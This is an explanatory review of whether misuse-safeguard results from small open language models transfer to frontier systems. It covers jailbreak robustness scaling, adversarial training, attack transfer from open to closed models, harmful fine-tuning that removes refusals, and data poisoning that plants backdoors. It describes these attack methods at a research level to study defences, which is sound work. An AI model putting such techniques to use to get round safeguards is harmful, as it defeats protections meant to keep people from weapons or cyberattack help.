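# Whether misuse-safeguard findings on small open models transfer to frontier systems

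## What small open models and frontier systems are, and what transfer means

Misuse safeguards are measures that keep a language model from helping someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or do other serious harm. Some change the model itself, through the text it learns from or the way its developer trains it, while others filter its inputs and outputs. Most published tests of safeguards that change the model use small open models, which anyone can download and which have roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer. The worry about misuse mainly concerns frontier systems, which are the most capable models of their time together with the filters, monitoring and access rules around them. These models are far larger, and companies often keep them closed. A finding transfers if it holds for another model that differs in size, training or deployment. Whether it does may well depend on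 the safeguard and on exactly what the finding claims.

### Weights and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and the weights are the values those numbers hold after training, though people use the two words almost interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. The training data and code may still be secret.

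In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts all the model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next piece of text, using text that now runs to trillions of such pieces. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, to give the kind of answer people prefer and, usually, to decline harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3 family, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), includes both base and post-trained models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the post-trained versions have "Instruct" in their names.

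Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to it. This leaves far fewer parameters to train. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 pair has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

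### Why academic work settled on 7 to 8 billion parameters

Memory explains a good deal. A parameter stored in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes, so the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill 16 gigabytes. Training also needs room for gradients, for the optimizer's records and for intermediate results. A rule of thumb in the University of Virginia's *Selecting a GPU for Fine-Tuning* puts the total at about four times the memory of the model itself, for the smallest possible batch of data. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of academic AI researchers, gives a price of $19,000 for an A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Together these figures give a rough bill for full fine-tuning:

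| Parameters | Weights | Full fine-tuning | A100s needed | Hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 64 GB | 1 | $19,000 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 560 GB | 7 | $133,000 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 3,240 GB | 41 | $779,000 |

The typical respondent to that survey, which ran in April 2024, could use four such processors (GPUs) for days at a time. Few could rent more, since 85% had no cloud-computing budget, a figure that *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) repeats in discussing the gap between universities and industry. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They also found a median of four GPUs, and Llama was the most used family of models.

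Hardware limits have loosened a little since then. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest hardware set-up reported in each language-processing paper. The median in 2025 had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, about the same as four A100s. By the rule of thumb above, four A100s could hold a full fine-tuning run on a model of up to 40 billion parameters, so memory alone does not explain why researchers usually stop at 8 billion.

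A careful safety study needs many runs, because an attack that fails under one configuration may succeed under another. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for how well safeguards survive changes to a model, tested 21 open models against nine kinds of change, with a 40-trial search for each pairing, or about 7,500 trials in total. Using a small model and low-rank fine-tuning keeps studies like this affordable. *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, from FinLoRA, a project that adapts language models to finance, puts one low-rank run on four mid-range GPUs at about $15.

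Earlier work also leads researchers to use small models. Anyone who proposes a new defence has to compare it with existing ones, and the easy way is to download models that other researchers have already defended. All five ready-made defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested are built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For seven further defences that they applied themselves, they used the default settings that the original papers gave for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A defence tested at 70 billion parameters would have had almost nothing to be compared with. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that unlearning research is also concentrated on models below 10 billion parameters.

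Some researchers are interested in small models themselves. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers models of 1 to 7 billion parameters because universities and small companies run these on their own machines. Whether the findings of such a study transfer to frontier systems matters only when someone else cites them as evidence about those systems.

### The safeguards

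Five kinds of safeguard come up throughout.

- Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.
- Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to its weights or internal activations, above all harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that weakens or removes them.
- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses the knowledge in a chosen body of material, the forget set, and keeps what is in another, the retain set.
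- Pretraining data filtering takes the dangerous text out before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it.
- Outer filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them.

Refusal training makes a model less likely to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Unlearning and data filtering aim to remove it or prevent the model from learning it. Testers therefore have to measure both how much dangerous knowledge a model has and how readily it shares it, and the field has a standard benchmark for each.

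### How WMDP and StrongREJECT score a model

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with four-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write. Their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes the public release as having 3,668. The score is the percentage of correct answers. A model with none of the knowledge should score about 25%, the rate expected from blind guessing.

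Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbouring topics and components related to the truly dangerous steps, because publishing questions about the steps themselves would have been hazardous. They note that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

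StrongREJECT measures what happens when someone makes a harmful request. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 313 requests that the major providers' models refuse. (A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers anyway.) A second language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

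score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 has rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5, and scores 0.625. Any refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing at all. When Souly and colleagues compared this automatic score with human ratings of 1,361 answers, the average gap was 0.077.

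The quality ratings are needed because keyword matching, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on the same scale. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For one family of attacks, keyword matching put the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a successful answer, at 96.0%, while a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria put it at 2.7%. Of 50 answers inspected from one model, 31 had only restated the request in English. Two studies of the same safeguard can therefore disagree just because they score answers differently, so anyone comparing a small model in one paper with a large model in another should check the scoring before interpreting the gap.

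StrongREJECT also limits the difficulty of its requests, which matters for transfer. It uses requests that a moderately capable model can answer, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This is sensible because it keeps the benchmark safe to publish and usable with small models. But it means that a score near 1 shows that a model complies, without showing whether it could help with anything hard.

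### Four ways a small open model differs from a frontier system

Size is the obvious difference, but outsiders often cannot determine the size of closed systems. For example, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count or architecture of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

That article lists the training data and methods as undisclosed too. These are part of the training recipe, which is everything about how a model was made apart from its size. The recipe includes the data, post-training, safety training and any distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Recipes differ between companies and change from year to year. An 8-billion-parameter model from one developer therefore differs from another developer's frontier system in both size and recipe.

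Frontier systems may also have hazardous capabilities that small models lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers released recent models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A safeguard that works on a small model may have had little hazardous capability to suppress.

Finally, a frontier system usually has safeguards outside the model itself. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. An Anthropic risk report also describes offline monitoring, access controls and a bounty for reporting weaknesses. Such safeguards can turn one set of weights into two products that an experiment on the weights alone could not tell apart. According to Anthropic's *System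 Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a single model in two configurations, and Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Open models are not always small. Anyone has been able to download a Llama model with 405 billion parameters since July 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Of the four differences, only the outer defences depend much on whether a model is open. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. The other three differences depend on which open model a researcher picks.

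### Four claims that may transfer separately

"The defence works" can mean several things. Suppose defence A cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 20% on a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 80% to 60% on a model with 400 billion.

The defence helps in both cases, so the direction of the effect has transferred, but its size has not. The defence cuts the success rate of harmful requests by 60 percentage points on the small model and by only 20 on the large one. A developer who relied on the small-model figure would expect one harmful request in five to succeed, but three in five would. Attackers can also try again. If the small model's 20% were the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. On the large model the figure would be above 99.9%. Against a persistent attacker,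 the two results are therefore much closer, and the defence protects neither model well.

In the same example, defence B cuts the rate from 80% to 40% on the small model and from 80% to 50% on the large one. B's effect transfers fairly well, but A works better than B at 8 billion parameters and worse at 400 billion, so a team that relied on small-model results would choose the wrong defence for the large model. Rankings can change even when the model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on a single 7-billion-parameter model. One led by 32 percentage points under the original test conditions and trailed by 50 after they changed how many answers each attack could produce and how one of them searched.

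The mechanism is the reason a defence works. Suppose researchers trace defence A's effect on the small model to one internal component, and disabling it raises attack success from 20% back to 80%. When they disable the matching component in the large model, the rate rises only from 60% to 62%. Something else is producing most of the benefit in the large model, so the explanation that was right for the small model is nearly useless there. Alternatively, A could work through the same component in both models but have a much weaker effect in the larger one, perhaps because that model has other routes to the same answer.

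Claims about mechanism are the hardest to check because they require access to a model's internals, which closed developers seldom give outsiders. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of where language models stop generalizing, was done without access to the internals of frontier models. It tested models from 25 million to 8 billion parameters, found consistent results across that range, and suggested that its general findings about mechanism would also hold for larger models. A pattern that holds across a 320-fold increase in size is real evidence for this, but going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters is another fifty-fold increase, and a closed frontier system will also have been built differently.

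## Resistance to adversarial prompts as models grow

An adversarial prompt is an input crafted to make a model do what its developer trained it not to do. Jailbreaks are the kind that matters most for misuse. Researchers call resistance to such prompts robustness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by attacking models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, an unusually wide range of more than 1,800-fold. All of these models are small next to a frontier system, so the study is evidence about frontier systems only to the extent that its trends continue at larger sizes.

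### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models run from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models differ almost only in size. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and more capable, with a training set of up to 18 trillion tokens. The study covered those with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

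The Pythia models learned six classification tasks: whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, whether two passwords match, and which of two words is longer. The Qwen2.5 models did the first four. Versions of Qwen2.5 that had already had safety training did a seventh task, refusing StrongREJECT's harmful requests. Three attacks each added a short string to the prompt. One picked the string at random, as a baseline, and the other two searched for a string that worked. The attack success rate counted only examples that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

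Without safety training, larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, the attack succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and size made no visible difference on the word length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but no better on spam.

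Robustness rose steadily with size only on the refusal task. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models in that task had been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety example. That is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from their classifiers, not the refusal task.

Attackers who spent more compute did steadily better against every model. The fitted relation has the odds of success growing as a power of the compute spent:

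ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a

Here ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b are constants for each model. If a were 0.5, an attacker with a 1% success rate would need four times the compute to reach about 2%. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models took about the same number at every size. Attacking a larger Qwen2.5 model therefore took more compute mainly because each step meant running a larger model.

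In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 50% success rate against safety-trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. An attack that uses the model's weights needed 20 times as much compute at 7 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion, but most of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times the size. A sensible attacker would instead choose a second attack, which reuses stock ways of disguising a request and takes less compute. It needed only 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model, and its success rate within ten attempts fell only from 99% to 94%. Post-training had a much larger effect than model size. In a different family, at a fixed 8 billion parameters, the second attack succeeded 50% of the time after one stage of post-training and 90% after a later one.

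### Adversarial training at different sizes

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, adds the attacked examples to its training data with the correct answers, retrains it and repeats the process. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

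Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. However, they were less compute-efficient, because the compute needed per example rose with size faster than the number of examples fell. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much compute per example. If a 1-billion-parameter model needs 12 rounds and a 10-billion-parameter model needs 4, the larger model uses a third as many examples but 3.3 times as much compute.

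The larger models' gain in sample efficiency is hard to interpret for two reasons. Where larger models began with an advantage, they kept it but didn't extend it, so part of their lead existed before adversarial training started. Howe and colleagues also gave the largest Pythia models 5 rounds of training and the smallest 60, to keep compute similar across sizes, while increasing attack strength over the same range for all of them. Large models therefore met strong attacks in earlier rounds, which may explain some of their faster progress.

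Model size also affected how well the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Larger models could usually resist an attack that put the added string in a slightly different place, while small ones improved slowly or levelled off. No model, whatever its size, reliably resisted attacks that moved the string much further. When the training used only random strings, small models gained more than large ones against the strongest attack. A defence tested on a small model may therefore look better or worse than it would on a large one, depending on how closely the test attack resembles the training attack.

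### Attack compute against defence compute

If both sides spend more, who gains? Howe and colleagues plotted the compute a defender spends on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that

A = c × D^s

where D is defence compute, A is the attack compute needed, s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence budget doubles the attacker's bill. Every model in the study had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, to take a convenient figure, a defender who spends 100 times more makes the attack only 10 times more expensive. So for a model of fixed size, the attacker gains when both sides scale up together.

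But the lines for larger models lay higher and further left, and a defender can move to one of those lines by switching to a larger model. Suppose a small model with 100 units of adversarial training takes 100 units of compute to attack. At a slope of 0.5, raising the training to 10,000 units would raise the compute needed for an attack to 1,000 units. If the developer used those 10,000 units on a larger model instead, an attack might take 20,000 units. The defender's compute would then have risen 100-fold and the attacker's 200-fold, even though each line still has a slope of 0.5. If the lines keep moving this way as models grow, defence will eventually gain the advantage.

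It is far from certain that the trend extends to frontier systems. It comes from models of up to 12 billion parameters doing classification, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The plot's two axes also measure different things. Defence compute is a one-time total that excludes pretraining the larger model, while attack compute is counted per input attacked. The plot can therefore show which side is gaining, but attack compute above defence compute does not mean the defender has won.

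OpenAI has since used adversarial training on a frontier system. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that learned by playing against a changing group of defenders. Training it took about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test scenario kept out of that training, the attacker's success rate fell with each generation from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

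This is good evidence that adversarial training still helps at the frontier, so the direction of the effect appears to transfer. It is little evidence of the effect's size, because later generations also trained against stronger attackers. The results also concern prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material the model reads, which is a different problem from a user's own request for dangerous help. GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the hardest attacks and scenarios that Wallace and colleagues held back.

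### Why the study used classifiers

Small models often fail to refuse harmful requests even without an attack. Among the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, the smallest refused only 56% of harmful requests in their original wording, and only those with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90%. An attack can do little to weaken refusal in a model that already answers 44% of the requests, so a fair comparison would have been limited to the larger models, which span less than a fivefold range of sizes. On spam detection, even the 7.6-million-parameter model was 98% accurate, which let Howe and colleagues compare models across a 1,500-fold range.

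Attacking classifiers is a less realistic test of misuse safeguards than jailbreaking a generative model. An attack on a classifier only has to flip one answer to another, while a useful jailbreak has to produce a long, coherent and correct response. The classifiers also had no dangerous knowledge to protect and no conflict between being helpful and refusing. On the two tasks closest to real safety training, judging helpfulness and harmlessness, no model reached 75% accuracy even without an attack. The results do apply quite directly to the classifiers that developers use as outer filters.

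Reward models offer another clear test. A reward model scores a language model's answers during post-training, so that the language model can learn to give answers that score well. An attack succeeds if it makes a bad answer outscore a good one, and nobody has to decide whether the text is harmful. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models from one family, none of which had any known adversarial training:

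| Parameters | Simple edits | Swaps guided by the model's weights | Swaps guided by another language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The first three columns give the share of attacks that raised a rejected answer's score above the preferred one's. The last gives how often an unrelated sentence raised a good answer's score. The middle-sized model was the most robust to edits and swaps, and the largest was the most susceptible to inserted sentences. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and they differ in more than size, since the largest started from Llama 3.1 and the others from Llama 3.2. Still, anyone who had tested only the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models would have wrongly predicted that the largest would resist edits even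 better.

Tamber and colleagues also show how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attacker's effort. On a model that retrieves relevant passages, adversarial training seemed to cut attack success from 72% to 9%. When the attacker searched more thoroughly, it cut success from 99.7% to 78%. A comparison between a small and a large model can mislead in the same way if one faced a weaker attack.

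### Larger and more capable models

Comparisons across model families also suggest that size has a modest effect at best. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven open models, where −1 would mean that every larger model was more robust. With so few models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12). The differences between developers were much clearer. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 17% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

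*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found almost no correlation (−0.12) between parameter count and attack success across ten frontier models, though the same model was more robust with extended reasoning on than with it off. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that larger models were more exposed to some optimised attacks. The paper attributes the weaker effect in GPT models to stronger safety training.

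*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found a more optimistic result in 21 models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, tested on tasks they had to learn from examples in the prompt. Greater capacity generally helped models tolerate corrupted prompts, but only once they could do the task with at least 70% accuracy on clean prompts. The trend was still uneven, with a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outscoring a 7-billion-parameter one.

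A less capable model can also look robust because it cannot follow what the attacker wants. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers inserted harmful text into the reasoning of models from several families. The smallest model in each family was the most robust, and also the most likely to ignore the inserted text. This kind of resistance would probably disappear as the model improved.

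Measured resistance also depends on how capable the attacker is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model attacking the other. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A frontier system can therefore look robust because the testers used a weak attacker. If attackers improve as fast as targets, much of the apparent benefit of scale may disappear.

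### More thinking time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more steps without making the model larger. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini varying amounts of thinking time. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a hostile instruction inserted, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as thinking time grew.

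More thinking was less effective against misuse. It helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, but an attacker that could keep rewording a harmful request usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity: once the rewording has removed the obvious bad intent, answering may no longer break the developer's policy. They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking time. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. This improvement would only delay a determined attacker.

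These findings from closed models have held up well on smaller open models, both where more reasoning helped and where it didn't. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one 32-billion-parameter model went from resisting about 35% of prompt injections to about 75%. More reasoning made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests, and an 8-billion-parameter model refused around 70% of them at every limit.

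What may not carry over is the effect on the whole system. Many closed systems hide their reasoning from users, while anyone who runs an open model can read it. If each reasoning token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals something is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they scored the reasoning itself. As the reasoning grew longer, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%, and the models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. Harmful text in the reasoning does not always give an attacker anything useful, but the same change to a model can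 make a system safer when the reasoning is hidden and less safe when it is visible.

### Attacks that move from open models to closed ones

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's weights, so attackers often develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on the closed one, with widely varying success. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) reports that attacks developed on open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters succeeded from about 2% to over 90% of the time on three GPT models. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), attacks developed on a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 82% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on newer closed models.

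Attacks can transfer between open models despite a wide gap in capability. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on a newer one with 8 billion. The attacks succeeded 99% of the time on the small model and 15% of the time within ten attempts on the larger one. Further effort on the small model soon stopped improving transfer.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that attacks in ordinary language generally transferred between models better than optimised strings of symbols, probably because developers train their models on similar text. Optimised strings depend more on the details of one model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) traces failed transfers to the original and target models giving weight to different parts of a prompt.

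Similarity between models may be a better guide than size to whether attacks transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters across 380 source-target pairs. Attacks transferred better when they were strong on the source model and when the two models represented text in similar ways, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Outsiders can seldom measure this similarity for a closed model.

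An attack's failure to transfer to a closed model is also poor evidence that the model is robust. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one of nine models and tried them on the other eight, where the attacks often failed. But when their attacker could adapt to its target, it found attacks that worked on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

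## How model size changes the loss of refusals under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, unlike an adversarial prompt, changes a model's weights, and a small change can undo most of the model's refusal training. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service that keeps the weights hidden. Such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

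### Early tests on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested one small open model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, and one closed model of undisclosed size, GPT-3.5 Turbo. After brief fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

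| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, smallest set | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Harmful examples, largest set | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Disguised examples, shortest run | 0% → 54.2% | 0% → 7.3% |
| Disguised examples, longest run | 0% → 68.2% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

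The disguised examples were designed to weaken refusals but contained nothing overtly harmful. The ordinary instructions had no harmful purpose, yet they also weakened refusals somewhat. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the largest harmful set lowered GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0% at best, still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

The effect clearly went in the same direction in the open model and the closed one. The table is much weaker evidence about size, because the two models were trained differently and OpenAI's service fixed nearly every detail of GPT-3.5's fine-tuning. Which model looks more vulnerable can also depend on the length of the fine-tuning run. On the disguised examples, Llama 2 looks far more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 after the shortest run but less vulnerable after the longest.

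Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) provided a cleaner comparison the same month in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They removed most refusals from Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with little loss of general ability.

### Speed, final harmfulness and usefulness

When people say that larger models are "more vulnerable" to harmful fine-tuning, they may mean any of three things:

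- **Speed of learning harm:** how much a model's behaviour changes for a given amount of harmful training.
- **Final harmfulness:** the highest score that a determined attacker can reach.
- **Usefulness:** how much the model's harmful answers would really help someone.

Suppose a short fine-tuning run takes a small model to a StrongREJECT score of 0.3 and a large one to 0.6, and a long run takes both to 0.85. The large model learns faster, but both end up equally harmful by that measure. The large model would still be much more useful if its answers were usually right and the small model's were usually wrong.

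How quickly fine-tuning removes refusals matters most for closed models, because a provider's moderation limits how much harmful material a customer can get into the training data. Someone who holds the weights can train for longer, so for open models, how harmful and useful the model ends up matters more.

There is good evidence that larger models are more useful after fine-tuning, and fairly good evidence that they lose refusals faster in most model families. Final harmfulness seems to change little between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

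### Larger models usually learn harm faster

Before 2024, the evidence on size was limited and mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) compared models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters from one family. In one experiment the two larger models were much easier to poison than the smallest, but in another the largest was the hardest to poison.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test on 24 open models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on mostly harmless data with a small amount of contamination, using three kinds in the study. Compliant answers to harmful requests represented a malicious user trying to get past moderation. Politically one-sided news commentary represented a well-meaning developer who had chosen data carelessly. Code that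 is secure in one situation but has a security hole in another represented a saboteur planting data that would give someone else's model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor.

The outcome was each model's learned score, meaning its score after fine-tuning minus its score before. For harmful answers this was the StrongREJECT score, and for the other two kinds Bowen and colleagues built similar scales. They then fitted

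learned score = α + γ + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters, α is a constant for each model family, γ is a constant for each level of contamination, and β is the effect of size. Because every family has its own constant, the estimate of β comes from comparing larger and smaller members of the same family, and general differences between developers drop out.

The values of β after each pass through the data were:

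| Contamination | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 5 passes | p-value after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| One-sided news | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code with a backdoor | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a β of 0.063 means that fine-tuning makes a model ten times larger gain about 0.145 more in harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a moderate effect, and it comes to about 0.24 across the whole 48-fold range of sizes. The backdoor result is in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

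Bowen and colleagues say that larger models learn harm more quickly, but their results do not quite separate speed from other effects of size. If small models were only slower, they should start to catch up with more passes over the data, and the effect of size should shrink. For harmful answers, the effect grew between the first and second passes, then stayed about the same. Perhaps five passes over lightly contaminated data were too few for small models to start catching up. Or the larger models may have been heading for higher final scores, since StrongREJECT also gives credit for specific and convincing answers, which larger models tend to write better.

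There are two obvious explanations for the trend. Larger models generally learn more from each example, as Howe and colleagues also found when training models to resist attacks, and this would help them pick up harmful behaviour. Alternatively, fine-tuning may remove the effects of refusal training more easily in larger models. Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing how fast models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Their news result gives some support to the first, because refusal training probably does little to stop a model from picking up a political slant.

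The study used only low-rank fine-tuning, and it's uncertain whether the trend holds for much lighter contamination. In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues found no consistent sign that it weakens as contamination falls, but a saboteur who plants text on the web would probably achieve a far smaller share than any they tested. (The number of planted documents may matter more than their share, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that this number hardly changes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.)

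### The Gemma 2 exception

Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned less harm than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had singled out this family because its trend was the lowest of the eight. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, so they pulled it towards the other families' estimates before testing it. For harmful answers, the corrected β after five passes was −0.063, as steep as the overall trend but in the opposite direction. They put the probability that larger Gemma 2 models are less vulnerable at 96% for harmful answers, above 99.9% for one-sided news and only 64% for code.

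They offer two possible reasons. One is distillation from a larger model, and the other is that the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, is unusually weak. It was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the slope may reflect that model's weakness more than the larger models' resistance. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found the 2-billion-parameter model slightly more fragile than a larger Gemma under harmful fine-tuning, which supports the direction of the exception but doesn't explain it.

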